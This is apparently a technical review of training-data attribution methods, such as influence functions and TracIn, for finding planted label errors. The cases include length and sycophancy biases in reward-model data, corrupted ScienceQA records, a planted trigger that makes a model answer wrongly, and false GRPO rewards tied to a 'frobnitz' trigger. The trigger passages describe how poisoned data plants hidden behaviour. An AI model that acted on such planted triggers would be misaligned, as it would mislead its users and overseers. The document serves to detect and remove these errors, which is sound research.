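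Storage was another obstacle, since the gradients of 100,000 pairs would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each by +1 or −1 at random, and summing the values within each of 65,536 equal-sized bins. This approximately preserves dot products and reduces a gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Compression hardly changed detection. With it, the AUROC was 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with 0.794 and 0.715 without it.

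### How well the scores found the flipped pairs

The target behaviour was the total loss on a validation set selected to oppose the planted bias. For length, the validation set was the Concise set, 2,629 held-out pairs in which the chosen reply was shorter. For sycophancy, it was the Less Sycophantic set, 171 held-out pairs in which the chosen reply had the lower sycophancy rating.

Min and colleagues compared influence with four other scores. Self-confidence ranks a pair as suspicious if the reward model gives its recorded label a low probability, and entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. The other two, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, measure how far the model's activations on a training pair are from its activations on the validation pairs.

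| Score | Length: AUROC | Length: average precision | Length: true negative rate | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: average precision | Sycophancy: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.664 | 0.711 | 0.121 | 0.489 |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.361 | 0.585 | 0.064 | 0.297 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.045 | 0.278 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.277 | 0.560 | 0.052 | 0.237 |
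| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.303 | 0.533 | 0.047 | 0.230 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.042 | 0.200 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, where recall is the share of flipped pairs that a method flags. The true negative rate is the share of unflipped pairs that the method leaves unflagged when its threshold is set to flag 80% of the flipped pairs.

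Influence performed best on every measure, even though the researchers gave two of the other methods an advantage. For Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, they reported results from whichever of the model's 32 layers gave the highest AUROC. Choosing the layer this way requires a record of the planted errors, so a developer searching for unknown errors could not do it.

An AUROC of 0.80 is less useful than it sounds when so few pairs are flipped. A threshold that catches 80% of the length flips (787 of 984) also flags 33.6% of the 14,016 unflipped pairs, or about 4,710. Only 14% of the flagged pairs are planted errors, so someone checking them would read about seven pairs for every error found.

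The sycophancy results are worse. The threshold that catches 500 of the 625 flips also flags about 7,350 other pairs, for a precision of 6.4%. Someone checking the flagged pairs would read more than half of the dataset and find one planted error in every sixteen pairs, compared with one in twenty-four when reading at random.

Planted errors are more concentrated near the top of each ranking, as the average precision of 0.237 for length indicates. A developer who can check only a few hundred pairs would therefore find errors in much more than one in seven of them. The true negative rates apply to a search for nearly all of the errors.

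Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three examples and asked them which reply in each pair was more helpful. These detectors give a single verdict for each pair, so they have no AUROC. At the same false-alarm rate, influence detected more of the length flips than either model, by 5.3% over GPT-4o and 25.6% over Gemini. For sycophancy, it led GPT-4o by 14.8% and Gemini by 11.9%. Giving Gemini 50 examples did not improve its results.

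On length, GPT-4o's result is close to that of influence, even though influence used 2,629 validation pairs selected for this bias. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge helpfulness better.

### A length rule as a baseline

None of the baselines used reply length, which is a serious gap because every planted length error is a pair in which the longer reply is marked as chosen. A rule that flags all such pairs would catch all of these errors without any reward model.

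The AUROC of this rule depends on how often the original labellers chose the shorter reply. They did so in 43% of the validation pairs, but the 984 flips among 3,000 training pairs imply only 33%. The rule correctly leaves unflipped pairs unflagged when the shorter reply was chosen, which is 39% of unflipped pairs at the first rate and 28% at the second. Its AUROC would be 0.69 or 0.64, respectively, because it does not rank the pairs it flags. Both values are above all four baselines in the table. Ranking the flagged pairs by length gap might raise or lower the AUROC.

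Influence still outperforms the simple rule, so it detects more than whether the chosen reply is longer. Even if it ranked every flipped pair above every unflipped pair with a shorter chosen reply, it would need an AUROC of at least 0.67 in separating flipped pairs from the remaining unflipped pairs to reach 0.80 overall. In those remaining pairs, the labellers themselves chose the longer reply. Influence could therefore partly distinguish planted preferences for longer replies from original ones.

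The extra information could come from the model's confidence, which affects the size of each gradient. The self-confidence baseline shows that the model's predictions contradicted flipped labels somewhat more often than unflipped ones. A combined ranking could put pairs with a longer chosen reply first and sort those pairs from lowest to highest confidence. If confidence separates flipped from unflipped pairs as well within this group as it does overall, the combined AUROC would be between 0.72 and 0.77, which would account for most of the gap between the simple rule and influence. With the reward model already trained, this ranking would take minutes to run and would show how much the influence calculation adds.

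### How much the validation set gives away

A developer who selects validation pairs with short winning replies has already guessed that length is the problem. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend designing the validation set for the bias of interest. They also tested what happens when the set is unsuitable.

Min and colleagues first replaced the Concise set with the Verbose set, 3,492 held-out pairs in which the longer reply won. The AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, far below chance, so the planted errors now looked like the most helpful pairs. The labels in the Verbose set came from the same labellers and were no less trustworthy. They suggest that the scores may follow verbosity more than the quality of the replies.

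The two numbers support this reading more strongly than the paper points out. Reversing the Verbose ranking would give an AUROC of 0.798, almost exactly that of the Concise ranking. If the scores contained a large component for quality, it would count against planted errors under both validation sets. That would help the Concise ranking and hurt the reversed Verbose one, so their AUROCs would differ.

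Some information about quality remains. The loss on the full validation set is the sum of the losses on the Concise and Verbose sets, so the influence scores also add, and their opposite length components partly cancel. Min and colleagues found that using the full set to detect planted errors still worked, though less well than using the Concise set. This is the relevant result for a developer who doesn't suspect a problem with length.

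Over five trials with random subsets of the validation set, detection of length flips stopped improving at about 50 pairs and detection of sycophancy flips at about 100. An expert could carefully label 50 pairs in a day or so.

The source of the validation pairs mattered a good deal. In another test, Min and colleagues kept the Anthropic training set but took 145 validation pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of replies that people rated for helpfulness and other qualities. In each pair, the more helpful reply was also the shorter. The AUROC was 0.620, about the same as for self-confidence, which needs no validation set. A shortage of pairs cannot explain the drop, because 50 from the original source had been enough.

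HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from a single keyword to long instructions, while those in Anthropic-HH are mostly simple questions. HelpSteer2's replies also come from a newer model. The model trained on the preference labels may represent reply length differently in the two datasets, so a gradient computed on one is less informative about the other. An expert who writes new test cases to probe a suspected bias could easily have the same problem.

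### Retraining on corrected labels

As a check, Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the model. They reversed half as many labels as they had planted, then the same number, then one and a half times as many. The table shows the share of held-out pairs on which the length model agreed with the labellers. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of pairs in each set.

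| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Top 3.28% reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Top 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Top 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy on the Concise set rose by 14 points and ended higher than that of the model trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the reversals corrected length bias already in the data as well as planted errors. They describe the loss on the Verbose set as small and worth accepting.

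Over all the held-out pairs (last column), accuracy rose by only about two points and never reached 50%. Even the model trained on the original labels did no better than guessing. Most of the improvement on the Concise set came from a general shift towards shorter replies, which is why accuracy on the Verbose set fell each time. A model that always preferred the shorter reply would score 100% on the Concise set and 0% on the Verbose set.

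The model may also not have learned the planted error well. After training on the planted flips, it preferred the longer reply in 47% of held-out pairs, compared with 42% for the model trained on the original labels. The flips moved the model in the expected direction, but it still had no overall preference for long replies. The AUROC of 0.80 therefore shows that influence can find the flipped labels, but it is little evidence of whether influence could trace a confident error, such as a strong preference for a bad long answer.

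The gain on the Concise set is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers used the same 2,629 pairs as the target for the influence scores and as the test after retraining, so they chose the reversals for their effect on the test. Using half the set for each purpose would have avoided this. They also didn't run a control that reversed an equal number of randomly chosen labels favouring the longer reply. Those reversals would probably also have raised accuracy on the Concise set.

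The sycophancy models did better than chance. Accuracy on the Less Sycophantic set was 62.6% with the original labels and 55.6% with planted flips. That difference is 12 pairs out of 171 and could be partly luck. Reversing the top 6.26% of labels raised accuracy on this set from 55.6% to 71.9%, but lowered it from 74% to 68% on 150 pairs where the more sycophantic reply had won. Accuracy on both sets together rose from 64% to 70%, so here the reversals seem to have improved the model's predictions as well as shifting them toward less sycophantic replies.

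A later workshop paper, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), filtered preferences between summaries using influence scores computed with a different approximation of the Hessian. Retraining on the filtered data raised accuracy by 1.5%. Developers may see gains closer to this size on ordinary data.

### Errors that were already in the data

The planted-error test counts every unflipped label as correct, but Anthropic's labellers also made mistakes. To look for these, Min and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs with their original labels and computed influence scores with the same validation sets. Four annotators, two of them co-authors, then judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random pairs. They chose the more helpful and honest reply, or declared a tie, without knowing which reply the original label favoured.

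| Pairs | Label judged wrong | Label judged correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

For length, the top of the ranking had 34 more wrong labels per hundred than the random sample, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 46. For sycophancy the difference was 22, with an interval of about 9 to 35. Influence therefore found errors that nobody had planted, which most tests of this kind never attempt. (A later section describes mislabelled pairs in the data for another model, OLMo 2.)

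Some of the errors are easy to recognise. When one user asked how long it takes to become a US citizen, the labellers chose a long, rambling reply that began with an admission of ignorance over a short one that gave the residence requirement and a typical processing time. In a sycophancy example, a user said they had confirmed online which of two banks was older. The chosen reply thanked the user profusely for checking, while the rejected one was brief and polite.

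A stricter survey would have compared the top 100 with random pairs in which the longer reply had won by a similar amount. The validation set ensures that nearly all the top pairs for length favour long replies. If the four annotators simply liked short answers more than Anthropic's labellers did, they would disagree with many labels favouring long replies, whether or not influence had picked them. The survey also involved no retraining, so it shows that wrong labels are concentrated at the top of the ranking, but not that they caused any particular behaviour.

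### Correcting the AUROC for existing errors

The survey implies that the planted test understates how well influence separates wrong labels from right ones. If 13% of the unflipped labels are also wrong, the method should rank them highly, but the test counts it as an error when it does.

When the AUROC compares a planted error with an unflipped pair, the unflipped pair has a sound label with probability 0.87, and the comparison is a fair test. With probability 0.13, it has a wrong one. If existing errors score just like planted ones, this second comparison is a coin toss. Writing $a$ for the chance that a wrong label ranks above a right one,

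$$0.80 = 0.87\,a + 0.13 \times 0.5, \qquad a = \frac{0.80 - 0.065}{0.87} \approx 0.845$$

The same calculation for sycophancy, with 33% of labels wrong, raises 0.711 to about 0.815.

The correction is larger for precision. If 13% of the 14,016 unflipped labels are wrong, there are about 1,820 existing errors, and the threshold that catches 80% of planted errors should catch about 1,460 of them. Counting these along with the 787 planted errors it flagged raises precision from 14% to 41%. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed 13% error rate, since nobody has checked the unflipped labels.

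Given sampling error alone, 13 wrong labels in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 21%, which gives a corrected AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88. The measured AUROC has a standard error of only about 0.01, not counting differences between training runs.

A further complication is that some planted flips may have hit labels that were already wrong and thereby corrected them. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives a general formula that covers this case. Let $\pi$ be the share of truly wrong labels among the planted pairs and $\pi'$ the share among the others. Then

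$$\text{measured AUROC} = (\pi - \pi')\,a + \frac{1 - \pi + \pi'}{2}$$

The calculation above sets $\pi$ to 1. If 13% of the flips corrected an error, $\pi$ is 0.87 and $a$ rises to about 0.91. The true share is probably smaller, because the length rule reversed only labels that favoured the shorter reply, and labellers who tend to prefer long replies would make fewer mistakes when they chose the shorter one.

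For sycophancy, where $\pi$ is 0.67 and $\pi'$ is 0.33, the general formula implies that even a perfect method could not measure above 0.67, but the actual result was 0.711. Either the survey overestimated the error rate and the true rate is below 29%, or the assumptions are wrong. Sampling error allows a rate that low, so the contradiction isn't conclusive.

The key assumption is that both groups are mixtures of the same two populations, so that wrong labels have the same distribution of scores in each group, and so do right ones. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out this assumption for corrupted data in general. It is doubtful here because planted length errors all favour the longer reply, while labellers also misread questions, miss factual mistakes and click the wrong button. Errors that have nothing to do with length should score as less harmful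 when measured on a validation set selected for short replies.

The survey provides a rough check on the correction. If the scores of right and wrong labels followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.845 and 13% of labels wrong, nearly 90 of the top 100 pairs in a dataset of 15,000 should have wrong labels. The annotators found 47 wrong labels and 15 ties. Existing errors therefore seem to score lower than planted ones on average. If so, planted errors outscore existing ones more than half the time, and the correction is smaller. Leaving aside flips that hit labels that were already wrong, the AUROC is more likely to be between 0.80 and 0.845 than to reach 0.845.

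### Alice and Bob, a labeller with the wrong priorities

In the experiments so far, most labels were correct and a small minority were wrong. Min and colleagues also simulated a labeller, Bob, whose mistakes run through the whole dataset because he values the wrong things. Alice, an expert with the right priorities, has time to label only 432 pairs. Bob labels the 8,218 pairs that make up the training set.

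The replies come from HelpSteer2, where people scored each one for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice and Bob weight these scores differently, and each prefers the reply with the higher weighted total. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she cares most about correctness and counts verbosity against a reply. Min and colleagues tried five versions of Bob, one of which has weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If one reply scores a point higher on correctness, the other scores a point higher on verbosity, and they are otherwise equal, Alice prefers the first by 1.37 points and this Bob prefers the second by 1.9.

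Bob's labels agreed with Alice's on about 73% of the training pairs. The same weights produced all of his labels, right and wrong, so none was accidental. The planted error is therefore a good model of a diffuse cause, even though the experimenters know exactly which labels Alice would have reversed.

Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels, computed the influence of each of his pairs on the loss over Alice's pairs, and split his data at the median influence. They treated the more harmful half as mislabelled. They then trained a support vector machine, which looks for the best linear boundary between two groups, to separate the halves using the differences in the four scores. The boundary's weights became Bob's new priorities.

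The five Bobs' agreement with Alice's labels rose by 15.8% on average. The cosine similarity between Bob's weights and Alice's, which would be 1 if their priorities were identical, rose by 0.45 from an average of about 0.37. Replacing influence with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours made Bob worse. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough for reasonably good results.

The median split marks half of Bob's labels as wrong when the true figure is about 27%, so a large share of the labels it marks must be correct. The method still works because it needs only the average difference between the two halves. If verbose winners are somewhat more common in the harmful half, the pattern is clear across thousands of pairs, even when the classification of any one pair is unreliable. When the cause is spread across many pairs, finding this kind of pattern may be more realistic than finding the responsible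 pairs.

However, the experiment relied on knowing the form of the error in advance. Bob's error lay in the weights he gave to four scores, and the support vector machine received exactly those scores and used a linear boundary, which was the right shape. A developer investigating an unexplained preference would first have to guess which features of the replies to measure. If they left out verbosity, the procedure could wrongly attribute the preference to complexity, which probably often accompanies verbosity.

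Min and colleagues mention other limits of the simulation, which used no human labellers. A real expert and a real novice would disagree about how correct a reply is, as well as about how much correctness matters. People would also be unlikely to revise their priorities by fitting a classifier to thousands of influence scores, and might instead look at only a few of the most extreme pairs.

After Bob changed his priorities, the reward model improved much less than the labels did, with its accuracy rising by only 2.2%. A single accuracy measured on 432 pairs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, although the average over five Bobs is somewhat more reliable. Correcting a large share of the training labels therefore changed the model's judgements only slightly, so most of its disagreement with Alice must have come from something other than Bob's priorities.

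## Corrupted answers and explanations in a science question set

When Min and colleagues swapped one validation set for another, the ranking of the planted errors went from good to far worse than chance. Li and colleagues studied this dependence on the target behaviour more systematically by planting wrong answers and wrong explanations in one set of science questions. The same attribution method could find one kind of error and almost completely miss the other, depending on the target they chose.

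The language models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce one recorded response to each question. The data contained no preference pairs, so applying the results to preference labels is an inference, although the mathematics of the preference loss supports part of it.

### Three choices behind an attribution score

Li and colleagues define influence as the change in a model's behaviour that would follow from a change to one training example. To compute it, someone has to choose the behaviour to measure, the change to the example (deleting it, say, or giving it more weight) and the training process that turns this change into a new model. The process could be one extra training step or a complete retraining. Li and colleagues call the three choices together a specification. If $B(q;\theta)$ is the behaviour of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a query $q$,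 the influence of example $k$ is

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\hat\theta)\right]$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the original model, $\theta_k$ for the model after the change, and the average covers any randomness in training.

Li and colleagues use the term "specification mismatch" for cases where two methods disagree because they estimate different things. If the methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one of them has an approximation error.

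To see how large a mismatch can be, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The model was simple enough for them to compute the effects of single examples accurately. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
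| Behaviour | Loss on the query, or the raw score of its correct class | 0.41 |
| Behaviour | Loss on the query, or the correct class's lead over the next best | 0.75 |
| Change to the example | Deleting it, or giving it substantially more weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One extra step, or retraining to convergence after a tiny change of weight | 0.04 |

They measured approximation error separately by holding the specification fixed and comparing estimated effects with computed ones. The two agreed well for small changes but less well for larger ones. A better approximation of the Hessian can reduce this error, but it cannot correct for a target that doesn't measure the behaviour the developer wants to explain.

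### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

ScienceQA is a set of multiple-choice school science questions with explanations. Li and colleagues took 5,000 of its records and left 4,000 unchanged. In 500 they kept the explanation and changed the answer. In one of these, the question was whether a car key is 2 feet or 2 inches long, and the response gave 2 feet as the answer after an explanation that 2 feet is too long. In the remaining 500 they kept the answer and replaced the explanation with one from another question.

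They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, for one epoch and then scored every record with gradient similarity, TracIn, TRAK and LESS. The targets came from 500 clean validation records. Explanation loss is the average loss over the words of the explanation, and response loss is the average over the whole response. The answer logit is the model's raw score for the answer letter, and the answer margin is that score minus the highest score among the other letters.

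The table shows the average precision for each kind of error. Each kind made up a tenth of the records, so guessing gives about 0.10.

| Target | Wrong answers | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer logit or answer margin | 0.64–0.94 | 0.242 (gradient similarity, answer margin) |
| Explanation loss | 0.11–0.13 | 0.596 (gradient similarity) |

With explanation loss as the target, the methods could hardly distinguish records with wrong answers from clean ones. This makes sense because the explanations in those records were sound, and training on them would help the model explain other questions. With another target, the same methods found most of the wrong answers, using the same model and training data. Someone who had tried only explanation loss could have concluded that attribution does not work on this model.

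Response loss covers both the answer and the explanation, but the longer part has more weight. In a response of 60 tokens (words or parts of words), a one-token answer letter contributes a sixtieth of the average. Li and colleagues found that response loss detected wrong explanations better than wrong answers, and they blame this dilution. They saw the same reversal between answer and explanation targets in two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

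### An error that depends on a trigger

In a second experiment, each prompt began by naming either a "Review Set" or a "Practice Set", and some prompts ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. The recorded answer was wrong only if the prompt named the Review Set and included the note. The training data contained 500 such records. Another 500 included the note but named the Practice Set and kept their correct answers, and 4,000 had no note.

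After two epochs, Qwen3-8B gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new prompts that met both trigger conditions. Its accuracy stayed at about 94% on prompts that met only one. Li and colleagues then used the planted answers to triggered prompts as the target for attribution. The table shows the average precision for finding the 500 planted records. Guessing would again score about 0.10.

| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
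|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

TracIn's score with response loss also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.223, compared with 0.028 for the answer logit.

All four methods had found wrong answers in the one-epoch experiment, but here only TracIn did well. It may have benefited from checkpoints saved before the model had fitted the planted records. But that can't be the whole explanation, because LESS ignores gradient size and did no better than gradient similarity.

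Activation similarity scored 0.492, but it placed 21.2% of the harmless records with the note in the top tenth of its ranking, about twice as many as guessing would. TracIn with the answer logit placed 0.1% of them there, so it distinguished records that met the combination of conditions from harmless ones that had the note.

Li and colleagues also checked the ranking by retraining without the 500 records that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit. These included 84% of the planted records, and removing them cut the rate of triggered wrong answers from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing all the planted records cut the rate to 5.0%, while removing 500 random records left it at 80.9%. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

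TracIn with the answer margin did about as well on this check, at 5.1%, although it left about 126 of the 500 planted records in the data. Those were evidently too few to teach the model the trigger, so a method can remove a behaviour without finding every example that caused it. By the same reasoning, deleting any one planted record from the full set would probably have changed little, even though the 500 together caused the behaviour.

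A single retraining run can mislead. LESS with response loss removed only 11% of the planted records, yet the triggered rate fell to an average of 62.0%, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points across three runs. These figures suggest that two models still learned the behaviour and one largely did not. A developer who had trained only that one would have concluded that LESS had found the cause.

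Li and colleagues then deliberately chose the wrong behaviour to explain. When they used the planted answer to a prompt without the trigger, TracIn's average precision with the answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.308. When they used the correct answer to a triggered prompt, it fell to 0.061. They treat both as failures, but the second ranking still separates the planted records from the rest. If all 500 planted records were at the bottom of the 5,000, the average precision would be 0.052, so at 0.061 nearly all of them were close to the bottom. They should rank low there because they make the correct answer less likely, and reversing the ranking would have found them.

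### Checking that the model learned the error

Gemma-2-9B learned the trigger about as well as Qwen3-8B, giving the planted answer to 82.7% of triggered prompts, and TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.855 on it. Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted answer to only 49.0%, and TracIn scored 0.464. Three models are too few to show that weaker learning lowered the score, particularly as activation similarity did better on Llama than on Qwen. But the difference illustrates why experimenters should measure what a model learned before they judge an attribution method.

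If a model never learned a planted error, the changed labels caused none of its behaviour. A method that ranked those labels low would be right, but scoring it against the record of planted errors would count this as a failure.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *DATE-LM*, a set of standard tests for attribution methods, by discarding planted errors that the model does not repeat. They chose 20 substitutions, such as Google for Microsoft, and made each one in half of the training examples whose correct answer was the original name. Including 3,000 unrelated facts, the training set had 5,473 examples, about 1,240 of them false. They then asked each model held-out questions about the same entities and kept a question as a test case only if the model gave the planted false answer in all five attempts.

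| Model | False answers after training with planted errors | False answers after training without them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 1.9% |

The two smaller models usually did not repeat the false facts. Without the filter, at least five of every six test cases for these models would have required a method to explain an error that the model did not make.

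The filter also selects for confident errors. A model that gives the false answer half the time has only a 3% chance of giving it in all five attempts, and it would need to give it about 87% of the time to have an even chance. At the rates above, filtering reduces the roughly 275 held-out questions to at most 25 test cases for Pythia-1B, 37 for Llama-3.2-1B and 120 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Jiao and colleagues retrained each model without the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity. On the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity and activation similarity had each recovered about 63% of the planted examples in the top 50 and ranked a planted example first in more than nine cases out of ten. After retraining, however, the false answers fell to 1.0% with gradient similarity and only to 20.2% with activation similarity. Two methods can therefore be about equally good at finding planted examples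 but differ greatly in whether they find the examples that most affect the model's answers.

The filter selected cases in which the original model was wrong every time, so some of those answers would probably have changed in any new training run. Jiao and colleagues report no baseline in which random examples were removed before retraining, which makes the comparison between methods more reliable than the size of either drop. The errors may also have been easy to correct, because each entity had on average about 62 false examples and as many true ones, and removing ten false examples was enough to put the true ones in the majority.

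An even stricter check is to remove the supposed cause of a behaviour from the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on ordinary text with and without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They used a fact to test attribution only if the full model knew it and the filtered model did not. In one corpus, the full model knew roughly 113 of the 601 facts that the text supported well enough to test, but only 52 met this condition. The filtered model still knew the other 61 or so, so it could learn them from sentences that nobody had identified as evidence. A planted error could have hidden support too, for instance if a flipped label repeats a bias already present in the rest of the data.

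### No target suits every method

Attribution results also depend on which number represents the behaviour that went wrong. In the image experiment with 20% wrong labels, Li and colleagues tried three targets on trusted images: the loss, the raw score of the correct class, and that score's margin over the highest-scoring other class. TracIn's average precision was 0.349 with the loss, 0.602 with the raw score and 0.468 with the margin. For LiSSA, an iterative way of computing the influence function, it was 0.535 with the loss, 0.421 with the raw score and 0.587 with the margin. The version of TracIn described earlier, whose AUROC was no better than guessing, used the loss. Switching to the raw score raised its AUROC to 0.716.

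The choice of target also affected retraining. When Li and colleagues removed the 10% of images that TracIn ranked most harmful, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with the raw score and 1.1 with the loss. The best target for a given method also varied. LiSSA did best with the loss when only 5% of labels were wrong.

Researchers have no common practice for choosing the target. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the log-odds of the correct class for most classifiers but the training loss for the language model GPT-2, and remarks that some choices work better than others. Experimenters who plant errors can try several targets and report the best, but a developer looking for an unknown cause has no record of the errors against which to compare targets.

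In another test, Jiao and colleagues found that the source of the target response also matters. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe responses among 10,000 ordinary conversations and searched for them using reference examples of unsafe behaviour. On one dataset, LESS had an average precision of 0.724 when the target was a response from the reference data, but only 0.006, no better than guessing, when the target was the trained model's own unsafe response. They attributed the drop to noise in the gradients. The result is discouraging for developers, who usually notice an error in something their model wrote, but nobody has repeated the test with a margin between two responses as the target.

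### From one preference pair to a validation set

For preference pairs, part of the problem has an exact answer. Because the loss on a pair depends only on its margin $m$, the influence of a training example $z$ on the loss is a multiple of its influence on the margin:

$$I_{\ell}(z) = -\sigma(-m)\, I_{m}(z)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends only on the pair that the developer wants to explain, so it is the same for every training example and cannot change their order. For a single pair, the loss and the margin therefore give the same ranking apart from the sign, and the training pairs that raise the loss most are those that lower the margin most. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for exact effects. If one target always rises when another does, both rank the training examples identically for a single query.

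The equivalence breaks down once a target adds up several pairs, because each pair then brings its own factor:

$$I_{\text{total loss}}(z) = -\sum_j \sigma(-m_j)\, I_{m_j}(z)$$

A validation pair with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.98, and one with a margin of +4 has a weight of 0.02. Suppose that slightly increasing the weight of a training example would lower the first pair's margin by 0.1 and raise the second's by 0.3. The example would count as helpful when measured by the average margin, which would rise, but harmful when measured by the total loss, which would also rise, by about 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.09.

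Neither sum is suited to explaining a single confident error. For example, a validation set of 1,000 pairs might contain 20 confident errors at a margin of −4, 200 uncertain pairs at 0, and 780 confident, correct pairs at +4. In the average margin, the pairs the model already gets right have 78% of the weight. In the total loss, the uncertain pairs have 75% and the confident errors have 15%. Each error has only 0.7%, so its cause can easily rank low.

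Dai, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) that accuracy cannot serve as a target because it stays constant under small parameter changes and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. They instead used the preference loss on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, averaged over the pairs for each grammatical rule. They note that this target gives the most weight to weak preferences.

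Their retraining results show that such a target can work well for its own purpose. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon and retrained. In all 15 cases and for all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. They measured accuracy on pairs that were not used to define the target. Accuracy generally fell most on phenomena that the models had not learned well, as one would expect if the loss mainly reflects preferences near the borderline.

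The reward-model experiments by Min and colleagues also concern average performance, as does *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, which used 100 randomly drawn validation pairs. Average performance is a sensible target for cleaning a dataset. However, a training example that improves accuracy by moving the score margins of many uncertain pairs from just below zero to just above it may have nothing to do with a pair that the model gets wrong by 4 points.

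A developer with one confident error should therefore use that pair alone as the target, or group it with other errors of the same kind. Within such a group, the choice between loss and margin matters little, because the loss gives the pairs similar weights (0.98, 0.95 and 0.88 at margins of −4, −3 and −2). A group also has an advantage over a single pair, whose gradient reflects its topic and wording as well as the feature that misled the model. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes some of the effect of what they share. For two of their four grammatical phenomena, Sindlinger and colleagues could not find the relevant training sentences by ranking them on the correct sentence's influence scores alone. They needed the difference between those scores and the incorrect sentence's.

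The ScienceQA results suggest a further step, which is to check what feature of a response the model prefers. A preference label covers a whole response, so a strong preference for a long, mistaken answer over a short, correct one could come from the length or from the mistake. The developer could write two more pairs, one in which both answers are correct and differ only in length, and one in which they have the same length and only one is correct. If the model strongly prefers the longer answer in the first pair and the correct answer in the second, the preference for length is the behaviour to explain, and the first pair is the better target. No experiment has tested this procedure on preference labels, but it would keep the developer from looking for wrong answers with a target that measures explanations.

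## A planted trigger word in reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, the training data were fixed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, and a reward takes the place of the label. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted false rewards in such training and tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts that had received them. Both the methods and a ranking that ignored the behaviour seemed to succeed, and the methods were more than four times as precise as guessing.

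### A false reward as a flipped label

Nautiyal used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and a reward function scores them. GRPO turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

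As with planted label errors, the experimenter falsifies the training signal at known places. If a group has only two responses and their rewards differ, the advantages are always +1 and −1. GRPO then learns only which response did better, as it would from a preference pair, so a false bonus that changes which response scores higher has the same effect as a flipped label. Nautiyal's groups had four responses, so one false bonus could corrupt three comparisons.

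### The trigger and the bonus

The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples of the association. The model then trained for 1,000 GRPO steps, writing 16 responses per step, four for each of four prompts. The planted errors are the responses that received an 8-point bonus during the first 200 GRPO steps. A random half of the responses in those steps were eligible for the bonus, and they received it if they contained QZXBT.

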